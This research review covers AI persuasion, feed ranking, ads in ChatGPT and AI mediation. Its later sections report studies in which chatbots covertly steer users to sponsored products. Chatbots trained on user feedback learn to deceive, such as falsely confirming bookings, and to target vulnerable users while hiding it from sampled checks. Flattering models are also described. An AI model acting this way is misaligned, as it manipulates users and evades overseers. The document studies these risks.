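Either way, this is the strongest evidence that a commercial feed has changed what people think. A shift of about five points in seven weeks is much larger than any effect found in the experiments on political ads. Since the algorithm pushed in one direction, its effects would not cancel out as rival campaigns' ads do. But party identification did not detectably change, and the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions about current issues shift faster than deeper political identities. The result applies to one platform in one year. It also doesn't confirm Russell's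 theory, because people who see more conservative posts may become more conservative whether or not that makes them easier to predict.

### Feelings towards the other side

Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Popular fears about feeds are greatest here, but experiments have found the least effect. Neither the chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram nor the cut in like-minded posts measurably affected it. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) note in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* that the X experiment had no measurable effect on it either.

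Milli and colleagues found that people felt worse about the other side just after reading the algorithm's political tweets, by 0.17 standard deviations. That effect may fade, or it may last in a weaker form that the Meta experiments were too imprecise to detect. When Stray and colleagues re-ranked thousands of people's feeds to be less divisive, polarization fell by only 0.03 standard deviations, a quarter of the smallest effect that Nyhan and colleagues could rule out. That was about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale of warmth. By comparison, the gap between American partisans has grown by an average of 0.6 degrees a year over recent decades. Ranking could therefore have a small effect on each person that grows somewhat over many years.

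These experiments all compare groups of readers, so they can miss an effect that reaches everybody. If ranking shows angry posts to more people, journalists and politicians have a reason to write more of them. Readers with chronological feeds then see those posts too, and they look like readers with ranked feeds even if ranking has made both groups more hostile.

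## Are conversational models better persuaders than people, and did advertising make them so?

Unlike an ad, which gets a second or two of someone's attention, a chatbot can answer objections for as long as the person keeps typing. Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments to measure how persuasive that makes it. AI models competed with human persuaders, many of them experts, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

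### Debaters, canvassers and tournament winners

In the first three experiments, people recruited online rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a written conversation, typically 14 minutes long, with a partner who argued for the proposal. The software picked a person or a machine as the partner at random and did not reveal which. Afterwards people rated the proposal again, and the researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change in a control group who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

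The researchers sought out three groups of skilled human persuaders. They held a four-round tournament among 1,154 members of the public and invited roughly the top tenth back. They recruited 56 debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policies that everyone would argue about. The researchers also recruited canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations on the job. The best persuaders in each group won prizes of up to £1,000.

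The AI models moved opinion by about 13 points on the 100-point scale, more than any human group:

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top tournament performers | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
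| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them. It showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's opinion, and what the AI would have written at any point. They improved by about one point, which could be due to chance.

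No individual human persuader's estimated effect reached the AI average. However, each debater held only about 18 conversations in the first experiment, too few to rule out that one of them was exceptionally persuasive. Among people who had opposed the proposal at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

AI is therefore superhuman at persuasion in the sense that matters most here, since it beat skilled, motivated people who had the same audience and medium. But typed chat favored the AI, because canvassers usually raise money in person and the software stopped the human persuaders from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. The experiments did not test speech, which is much faster than typing for people and lets them use tone and expression. The persuaders were also strangers to their audience, and a friend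 or family doctor might do better.

### Thirty-seven claims in a conversation

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write. The AI models' replies averaged 294 words and took under a second. Over six replies, that comes to roughly 320 words from a debater and 1,760 from a model.

When Hackenburg and colleagues limited some of the models to the debaters' speed and message length, the models' lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, give or take about 1.7 points.

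Longer messages have room for more facts. At full speed the models made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and when slowed down about 12, where a claim might be a statistic about rents. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in how far they moved opinion, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. People seemed unable to tell accurate claims from false ones, since the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had made things up.

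The number of claims probably isn't the whole explanation. The coached debaters' total works out to between four and five claims per conversation, and the slowed models made more than twice as many but did no better than the debaters. Slowing a model down also changes more than the number of claims. It gives people time to think of objections, and they felt less understood by the slower models and enjoyed the conversations less.

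Telling a model to use more facts doesn't always make it more persuasive either. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared a plain instruction to persuade with one that emphasized information. Emphasizing information barely changed the effect of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and reduced that of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points.

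### What makes one model more persuasive than another

AI's lead over ordinary political advertising is recent. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found in experiments that Claude 3.5 and 3.7 were about as persuasive as videos of people making the same case, including real campaign ads. By August 2025, the newer models that Chen, Kalla and Le tested were more persuasive than the video. On whether illegal immigrants should qualify for lower tuition fees, the models raised support by 20.3 points on average, compared with 13.5 for a video. The video lasted a minute at most and a chat takes several times as long, so part of the gain may come from the extra time.

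*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, an earlier project from some of the same researchers who ran the contest with the debaters, looked for the source of such gains. It tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues, and estimated how much each change to a model added to its effect on opinion:

| Change | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 |
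| Choosing the most persuasive of several draft replies, open models | 2.3 |
| The same, commercial models | 0.6 |
| A prompt to give facts and evidence, instead of a plain prompt | 2.3 |
| Personalization | 0.4 |
| OpenAI's revisions to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 | 3.5 |

The second and third rows come from training aimed at persuasion. The team trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one. With this method, a model small enough to run on a laptop went from about 6 points to 9, as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations added almost nothing.

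Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found the reverse in a smaller experiment with 835 people. Training on persuasive arguments raised a small model's persuasive effect by 0.30 standard deviations, and further training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments added nothing. But their model wrote single texts instead of holding conversations. Just before this training, they had also trained it on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing requests, so much of its gain may have come from learning to write a normal argument.

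The most persuasive models in the 2025 project also tended to be less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, compared with 78% under other prompts. Falsehood itself didn't seem to help, since a model told to make facts up made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look like a by-product of producing so many claims so quickly.

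### From opinions to actions

Advertisers want people to act, and people who agree with a message don't always act on it. In the fourth experiment of the 2026 contest, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more, and those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more. Claude's effect was more than three times as large, but that ratio is rough because the estimate for the canvassers is uncertain (between 1.5 and 11.6 pence). The 14.7 pence gap between Claude and the canvassers is far too large to be chance.

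AI can also get people to sign real petitions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked models to argue for petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered their name and email address.

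The number of claims explains much less here. In the second petition experiment, the prompt that emphasized facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of eight at getting signatures. It added 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that let the model combine every technique. Across models and prompts, the effect on opinions did not predict the effect on signing. Opinions moved most among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose most among those who already did. Much of the effect on behaviour may therefore come from prompting people to act on views they already hold, which is also how Seufert describes most advertising.

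Participants gave up little in either case. Signing took about a minute, and the donors were giving away money the researchers had just handed them. A model that can raise 21 pence this way may be much worse at selling someone a £100 pair of shoes.

### Ten months later

In September 2026, the researchers asked the people who had argued about policy with AI models, debaters and canvassers five to ten months earlier to rate the same proposals again. Among the 2,782 who did, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (uncertainty range 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect when donors received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation.

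More of the effect remained in studies with shorter follow-ups. In the 2025 project, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the first of the 2025 experiments that compared Claude with videos, 57% of Claude's effect on views about immigration remained after five weeks. The studies used different models and issues, so their results don't form a single decay curve, but together they suggest that most of the shift from one conversation disappears within a few months.

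Part of the effect lasted ten months, and people who had merely told the researchers what they wanted to hear would have had little reason to do so again after that long. If long, rapid messages worked only by overwhelming people, the AI's effect should also have faded faster than the debaters', but it did not. However, the lasting change was only two points on a 100-point scale, far less than the phrase "superhuman persuasion" suggests. Repeated conversations might add up to more, but these experiments did not test that.

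### One open conversation and eight weeks of hints

People in these experiments had agreed to discuss a set topic for pay. Velez and colleagues studied what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, the assistant gave some of them the hints about a universal basic income described earlier. These hints moved support by about 1 point, compared with 21 points for one open chat.

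The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of its conversations with this group, and the relevant sentences typically came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the open chat. Receiving more of these hints didn't seem to change people's views more. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the assistant the most opportunities to hint. The third predicted to give the most had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third predicted to give the fewest, but their views shifted no further.

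Timing accounts for some of the difference. The researchers measured the open chat's effect immediately afterwards, whereas a hint might have been weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had given the assistant a chance to deliver the message in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect of receiving it was about two-fifths of the open chat's. This group was not random, so the estimate is only suggestive, but it fits the fading that other studies found.

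The assistant could persuade people when they had a reason to discuss the subject. In a separate test, the researchers paid users to talk to it about social media. A version instructed to present social media favourably shifted their views by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. The shift was about half as large as that from the open chat about basic income, but five times as large as that from eight weeks of hints.

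Users also noticed the hints to some extent. They rated the assistant as slightly more biased than the control group did and were slightly less willing to keep using it, each by a little over a tenth of a standard deviation. A company could make the hints stronger, but more people would notice. However, the researchers changed only the assistant's instructions and told it to be discreet. A company that trained a model to steer its users over years might persuade them more effectively, and one that slanted its answers on many subjects would have far more opportunities to do so.

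The main obstacle for a persuader is therefore getting people to talk to the chatbot. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures showing that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting during a week in late September 2026, shortly before the US midterms. Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a chatbot campaign would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of getting voters to talk to it, compared with $100 for conventional methods. But they thought conventional campaigns were much easier to expand, because a campaign can buy another million ad showings in an afternoon but has no comparable way to buy willing conversations.

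### What advertising contributed

Advertising did not directly produce this ability. The models that beat the debaters were general-purpose ones, including versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and the researchers simply instructed them to argue. Their advantages were broad knowledge and fast, fluent writing, which also make them useful for homework and office work. AI companies don't publish their full training data, but text from the web must include a lot of advertising copy. However, the copy alone doesn't include the records of who clicked or bought that the ad industry has spent two decades collecting.

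Some language models do learn from such records. Jiang and colleagues trained AdLlama on Facebook click data, and *RELATE* (2026) describes another ad-writing model, whose reward includes the conversion rate. But these systems write short ads and do not hold conversations.

Training a conversational model on ad records would probably not make it much more persuasive. The 2025 project recorded how far each person's opinion moved in 56,283 conversations, and training on that data made commercial models only 0.6 points more persuasive. Clicks on ads are much less direct evidence of persuasion. The scheme that Barnes imagined in 2021 would have collected 30 million conversations, more than 500 times as many, and data on that scale might achieve more. But a company would have to collect those conversations deliberately, because ad logs don't contain them.

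The companies' ranking also counts against the idea that advertising was the source. Claude was the most persuasive model both in the contest with expert humans and in Chen, Kalla and Le's tests. Its maker, Anthropic, earns its money from subscriptions and business contracts, and promises in *Claude is a space to think* to keep ads out of Claude's conversations. In Chen, Kalla and Le's first experiment, Gemini ranked in the middle, although Google has one of the world's largest stores of advertising data. Grok generally came last, although its maker, xAI, had bought X and its ad business a few months earlier. If ad data made models persuasive, we would expect roughly the opposite order, though four companies are too few to establish a pattern.

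Commerce in a wider sense contributed a good deal, including money from advertising. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017, when ads brought in more than 80% of its parent company's revenue. Meta, which still earns nearly all its revenue from ads, released the Llama models that the 2025 project trained for persuasion. Google has also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. Without advertising, the field would probably have developed more slowly or with other backers. But this money paid for general research, and it would have advanced the underlying technology in the same way if it had come from another industry.

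Users supplied feedback as well as revenue. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company tests new versions of ChatGPT on a small share of users and compares their ratings and usage, much as feed engineers do. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update whose training had also rewarded answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. Users who tried the update in tests had liked it, but the model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days after its release.

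This loop closely resembles the one behind engagement-driven feeds, but it doesn't obviously teach a model to change minds. A model that earns approval by agreeing with people learns almost the opposite, although flattery might make them trust it more. The best evidence that commercial training can make a model more persuasive is the 3.5-point difference between two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size. OpenAI has not said enough about how it trained them to show whether user feedback caused the gain. Even if it did, the feedback came from users of an assistant that had no ads at the time.

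Hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week because companies made the products useful and often free. The persuasion experiments had to pay for participants, but ad systems could find people who are likely to respond and invite them into a conversation. This would combine the cheap reach of ads, which hardly persuade people, with the persuasiveness of chatbots, whose users seldom raise the subject themselves. These experiments did not test the two together.

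## What happens when advertising enters conversational assistants?

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, less than two years after Altman had called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling". The first ads went to American adults who used the free version or Go, which cost $8 a month (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) said that more expensive plans would carry no ads, that free users could opt out if they accepted fewer messages a day, and that OpenAI would keep ads away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics. OpenAI is therefore not selling the political persuasion that most chatbot experiments have measured.

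OpenAI's ad business grew quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), published on 31 August, reports ad revenue at an annualized rate of $1 billion, the amount the company would earn in a year if sales held at that pace. More than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns by 21 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, up from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

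This is still small by the industry's standards, since Meta takes in $1 billion from ads about every day and a half. OpenAI aims to earn $2.5 billion from ads in 2026 and $100 billion in 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). If the annualized rate only reached $1 billion at the end of August, ChatGPT had earned at most about $560 million from ads by then. To meet the 2026 goal, it would have to earn the other $1.94 billion in four months, at almost six times the August pace, which gives the company a strong reason to make its ads work better.

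### How ChatGPT chooses and prices an ad

Suppose the woman looking for running shoes asks ChatGPT which pair would suit a first marathon. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how a separate system looks for an ad while one model writes the answer. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries and lists of numbers to find matching ads, and a language model reads the conversation and suggests candidates. The system checks the candidates for relevance and likely engagement and removes any that break its rules, then an auction picks the winner from the rest. The winning ad appears below the answer, with a neutral introduction written by another model. If the ad arrives too late, she gets the answer without it.

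Advertisers write "context hints" instead of buying exact keywords. These hints describe the conversations where their product might be relevant, and the system treats them as guidance. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, adds that the system can also use a person's wider activity in ChatGPT if she has left ad personalization on. The system might then consider a training plan she asked for in January.

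OpenAI runs what it calls a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. It doesn't give the formula there, but in the usual version the ad with the highest product of bid and relevance wins, and its owner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. Suppose one shoe company bids $5 a click and has a relevance of 0.6, while another bids $4 and has a relevance of 0.9. Their scores are 3.0 and 3.6, so the second company wins and pays

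price per click = runner-up's score ÷ winner's relevance = 3.0 ÷ 0.9 = $3.33.

OpenAI suggests that advertisers who pay by the click start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5. They can also pay for views.

An advertiser can also ask the system to show its ads to people likely to buy rather than people likely to click. OpenAI's *Conversion-optimized Campaigns* explains that the advertiser first sends OpenAI its sales data, through a tracking pixel or a direct connection, and sets a maximum bid per conversion. The system calculates a bid from that maximum and each person's predicted chance of buying, much as Facebook's auction does. The advertiser still pays for clicks or views, so it bears the cost if the prediction is too high.

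With payment by view, the system also learns from purchases by people who saw the ad but didn't click it. OpenAI recommends this option because people often come back later to buy. They do, but the option also credits ads with more sales that would have happened anyway. Someone who asks about marathon shoes has probably already decided to buy a pair, though an ad could still change which shop gets the sale.

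### Doubts about the returns

There is little public evidence that these ads are profitable for advertisers. OpenAI cites an online shop whose ads brought in three times what they cost over 28 days, but doesn't say how much those customers would have spent without the ads. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that several days before the $1 billion announcement, agencies were complaining on LinkedIn that they saw no results. Advertisers had also complained that OpenAI gave them too little data to tell whether the ads brought in business, according to eMarketer's *ChatGPT ads shift from clicks to conversions*.

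OpenAI announced more measurement tools in October in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). But in late November, Osmundson still warned advertisers in *ChatGPT Ads Are Growing Fast* (2026) that cheap clicks could mislead them and that they should judge the ads by sales and serious enquiries.

OpenAI has also signed deals with Magnite and PubMatic to fill unused ad space in ChatGPT, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*. Advertisers use the two companies' software to buy ad space. The deals suggest that OpenAI has more ad space than it can sell by itself. The number of advertisers rose fivefold within two months, which shows that many businesses want to try the ads, but it's too early to tell how many will keep paying.

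### What the companies promise

OpenAI's central promise is that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. It tells users that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter what the model writes. Asad Awan, who leads monetization at OpenAI, has said that the model has no information about when an ad is present, according to Search Engine Land. He also said that OpenAI puts users' trust ahead of revenue.

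Other companies have made different choices. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, compared their official statements as of May 2026:

| Assistant | Stated position on advertising |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below the answer, with a line explaining how they relate to the conversation |
| Google AI Overviews (summaries in search) | Ads above and below the summary, and inside it in some countries |
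| Meta AI | Conversations may help choose the ads people see elsewhere on Meta's apps; no announced ads in the chat |
| Perplexity | Shopping in the chat; sellers cannot pay to appear among related products |
| Claude | No ads, and no advertiser influence on answers |

Google said in January that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, Fortune reported. Anthropic mocked OpenAI's decision in a series of Super Bowl ads, according to SiliconANGLE.

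Qiu and Mei knew of no publicly documented product that auctions ad space within the text of an answer. But researchers have designed such auctions, including one in which advertisers bid on each small piece of text as the model generates it. Companies that keep ads out of their answers are therefore choosing to do so.

### Two thousand readers choose a book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how much influence a company would gain by promoting products within an assistant's answers. They recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose one to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. The software randomly designated a fifth of the books it displayed as "sponsored", so people who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

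Some participants used an ordinary search page with two unlabelled sponsored books at the top of every ten results. The rest described what they wanted to a chatbot, which displayed its suggestions in a row. The chatbot ran on one of five models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. In the simplest chat version, sponsored books came first in the row but had their ordinary descriptions. In the other three, the researchers told the model to steer people towards the sponsored books. One of these three versions warned people in advance and labelled the sponsored books. In another, the researchers also told the model to hide what it was doing.

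| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, model persuades, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model persuades and hides it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is an average across participants. Each participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

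Replacing the search page with a chatbot added 4.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Telling the chatbot to persuade added another 34.4 points. The five models did not differ reliably, so it seems any leading model can do this when a company asks.

The warning and labels lowered the share of people who chose a sponsored book by only 5.7 points, a difference that could be due to chance, though the standard errors are also consistent with a true reduction of about 12 points. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed the label but didn't treat the chatbot's advice as advertising. A banner ad is easy to discount because it stands apart from the rest of the page, whereas here the same chatbot described every book.

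Hiding the persuasion made it weaker because the models used fewer of their tactics, but it still worked far better than either kind of placement. Only 14.6% of people in that version said they had noticed any bias, compared with 22.3% when the model persuaded openly without labels. Those who did notice were usually right about which books the model was promoting, so the main difficulty was noticing the promotion at all.

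The models gave sponsored books longer descriptions, by 67 words on average in the open version, and almost always praised them in superlatives. They seldom invented facts. The best predictors of a sponsored choice were caveats about the other books and dull descriptions of them, followed by tailoring the pitch to the reader. The models chose which tactics to use in each conversation, so the data don't show whether the tactics caused the choices. A human bookseller could use the same tactics, but the experiment didn't include one. It therefore shows that the models were effective, but not that they were more effective than people.

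### A book or a dollar

After choosing, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between the versions. Salvi and colleagues take this to mean that the models really convinced people, since those who had only given in to pressure would have taken the money more often.

Another reading is that most participants didn't care much which book they got. The books cost $7.40 on average, and about two-thirds of people gave theirs up for a dollar. It is probably much easier to steer someone's choice between two novels they would barely miss than between two laptops. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of product, a cheap one, in a single session.

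The researchers then told participants which books were sponsored and let them choose again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each persuasion version and by 1.2 points in the search version. Only about a third had kept the book before the disclosure, so the 5-point drop means that roughly one in seven of them changed their minds.

The result isn't directly comparable to the much smaller effect of the typical Facebook campaign, which adds two buyers per 10,000 people. Everyone in the experiment had come to choose a book, so the chatbot only had to influence which one, whereas a Facebook ad has to interest people who were looking at their friends' photographs. The persuasive chatbots also didn't raise the share of people who preferred a book to a dollar, so they moved demand from some books to others without measurably adding to it.

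But people do use assistants at the moment of choosing, and OpenAI promotes its ads to businesses on exactly that basis.

### Beside the answer or inside it

In the experiments, promoting a product had a large effect when the answer included arguments for it, but little effect when the product was only placed beside or among the suggestions. The experiments did not test ads like ChatGPT's current ones, which are labeled, sit below the answer and, by OpenAI's account, do not affect it. The placement version comes closest, but it put the sponsored books among the chatbot's own suggestions. ChatGPT's ads also have the advantage of being chosen for relevance, while the sponsored books were chosen at random.

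On 16 September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, a newer format that moves closer to persuasion. Someone who clicks on an ad can start a labelled conversation with a business's sponsored agent, ask it questions and follow a link to the business's website. *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that the test covers selected advertisers in the United States and that OpenAI keeps these conversations separate from ChatGPT's own answers. The persuasion experiments did not test this combination, in which an ad system finds likely buyers and a chatbot then talks to them.

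The person has chosen to talk to a seller, however, and can compare what it says with ChatGPT's original answer, whereas participants in the book experiment had no other answer to compare. The Next Web (2026) argued in April that ads in the form of a dialogue could make commercial content harder to tell from ordinary content than anything Google or Meta has tried. The risk seems greatest if people stop noticing whether they are talking to ChatGPT or the seller, since the labels in the book experiment had so little effect.

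### How the separation could wear away

OpenAI could drop its promise openly, and its revenue goals give it a motive. Answers could also become more commercial without anyone deciding that they should. Under a flat subscription, each extra message uses computing power and brings in no extra revenue. With ads, each extra message is another chance to earn money, so the company has more reason to keep people talking.

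Suppose engineers test two versions of ChatGPT on people who ask how to run faster. The first recommends a training plan. The second also recommends lighter shoes, and the ads below its answer get more clicks. If ad revenue counts when the engineers choose between the versions, they will pick the second, even though neither model was shown any ads. Experiments by Krueger and colleagues showed that this kind of selection can bring out behaviour that the training itself doesn't reward. Running the ads on code separate from the answer model would not prevent this. OpenAI would need to keep ad revenue out of its decisions about the answer model, and outsiders can't check whether it does.

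Training a chatbot on users' approval can teach it to manipulate them, even without ads. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small chatbots to earn good ratings from simulated users. The chatbots reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. One that helped with travel bookings learned to tell users that a failed booking had gone through, because users who believed this rated it higher. When only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the chatbots learned to recognize those users and behaved properly with everybody else, so a company that checked a sample of conversations could easily have missed the manipulation. Filtering out bad replies during training helped in some settings but produced subtler manipulation in others.

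The researchers wrote the simulated users to be vulnerable, so the study shows what this kind of training can teach a model, not how often it happens. The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-known real case, though it was much milder. OpenAI said that the reward for thumbs-up ratings had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but the company released the update anyway. Its release checks did not include a test for flattery.

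Later reporting suggests that the pressure continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that OpenAI had favoured that version partly because people who tried it were more likely to come back every day. They also reported that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that a safer model was not connecting with users and set a goal of raising daily use by 5% by the end of the year. The first ads appeared four months after that announcement to staff.

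Later research found that people reward flattery even when it serves them badly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, a flattering model made people more certain they were right and less willing to make peace. Participants also trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that judged its models by ratings or return visits would therefore tend to choose the flattering one.

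Training a model on sales may push it towards dishonesty more directly. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained language models to win over simulated customers. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%, although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. A business that trained its sponsored agent on conversions would create the same incentive, though real customers may be harder to fool than simulated ones, and they can complain or return the goods.

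Companies also have reasons to limit steering, since an assistant's appeal depends largely on trust and people can switch to one without ads. Participants in the book experiment thought less of their choices after learning about the steering, and users whose assistant hinted at political arguments for eight weeks became slightly less willing to keep using it. OpenAI reported in March that its ads had not affected its measures of users' trust. That result is consistent with answers that have stayed independent of the ads, but also with steering that users don't notice.

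## Can AI mediators help groups agree?

Meta trained AdLlama to write ads that people click. Google DeepMind used much the same method to build the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator trained to write statements that people with different views will endorse. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who thought that people can reach agreement by reasoning together under fair conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the system and reports experiments with 5,734 people in Britain.

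### Sixteen drafts and a simulated election

Suppose five residents use the AI mediator to discuss the street their town may close to cars. Each privately writes a paragraph about what should happen and why. People in the experiments had five minutes for this, wrote 65 words on average, and never spoke to each other.

A language model reads the five paragraphs and drafts 16 statements for the group. A smaller model then predicts how each resident would rank them. It learned from earlier participants' rankings, using the same formula as AdLlama's reward model, but its scores also depend on what each resident wrote. If a shopkeeper has complained about deliveries, the model might predict that she will favour a draft that mentions loading bays.

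The system treats these predicted rankings as votes and counts them by the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time. Here is how it works for three residents and three statements:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper | Keep the street open | Close it at weekends | Close it all week |
| Cyclist | Close it all week | Close it at weekends | Keep the street open |
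| Parent | Close it at weekends | Close it all week | Keep the street open |

Counting only first choices would produce a three-way tie. Closing at weekends wins when the options are compared in pairs. It beats keeping the street open by two votes to one, because the cyclist and the parent prefer it, and it beats closing all week by two to one, because the shopkeeper and the parent prefer it.

Majority preferences can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The Schulze method then compares chains of victories, rating each chain by its narrowest victory. A statement wins if its strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as that rival's strongest chain back. With three voters, every victory in such a cycle is two to one, so all three statements tie.

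The method also stops nearly identical drafts from splitting the vote, which matters when one model writes them all. Suppose three of the five residents want the street closed on weekends and two want it closed all week. If each person voted for a single favourite, three nearly identical weekend drafts could get one vote each and lose to an all-week draft with two.

The system runs this election several times and shows the winners to the residents, who rank them themselves. Each resident then privately criticizes the statement that came first. The models use the criticisms to produce new versions, and the residents vote again. They then choose between the best early statement and the best revised one. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

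The election still follows majority rule. If four residents rank the same statement first, it wins however much the fifth dislikes it. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that an earlier system tried other rules, including one based only on the least satisfied person's view. But those rules compare how strongly people feel, so people can gain influence by exaggerating.

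### A narrow win over amateurs

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to be the mediator. The other five ranked the mediator's statement against the machine's, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, even after the researchers adjusted for length, since its statements averaged 126 words and the human mediators' averaged 105.

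Another 155 people, who had not been in the groups, found the machine's statements clearer and more informative. They saw no reliable difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

The human mediators were ordinary participants with some training in writing group statements. As an incentive, they could earn a bonus of up to about half their basic pay. But a professional mediator would also ask questions, notice what somebody was avoiding and suggest trades, which the task did not allow. The comparison also left out the round of criticism.

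The Habermas Machine narrowly beat motivated amateurs at writing a paragraph, but it has not been shown to outperform people skilled at that job. Persuasive AI passed a much harder test when it beat champion debaters and experienced canvassers.

It also ran on Chinchilla, a 2022 language model far weaker than the models that beat the debaters. A newer model might do better, but Tessler and colleagues found evidence that their specially trained system outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and more recent model that they only prompted. Specialized training did little to make commercial models more persuasive. If mediation depends more on such training than persuasion does, its progress will depend more on somebody paying to collect the data.

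People may like the machine partly because they assume software is neutral. MINT's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarizes a letter by Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg, who suggest that people may trust the system because they misunderstand design choices such as its ranking method.

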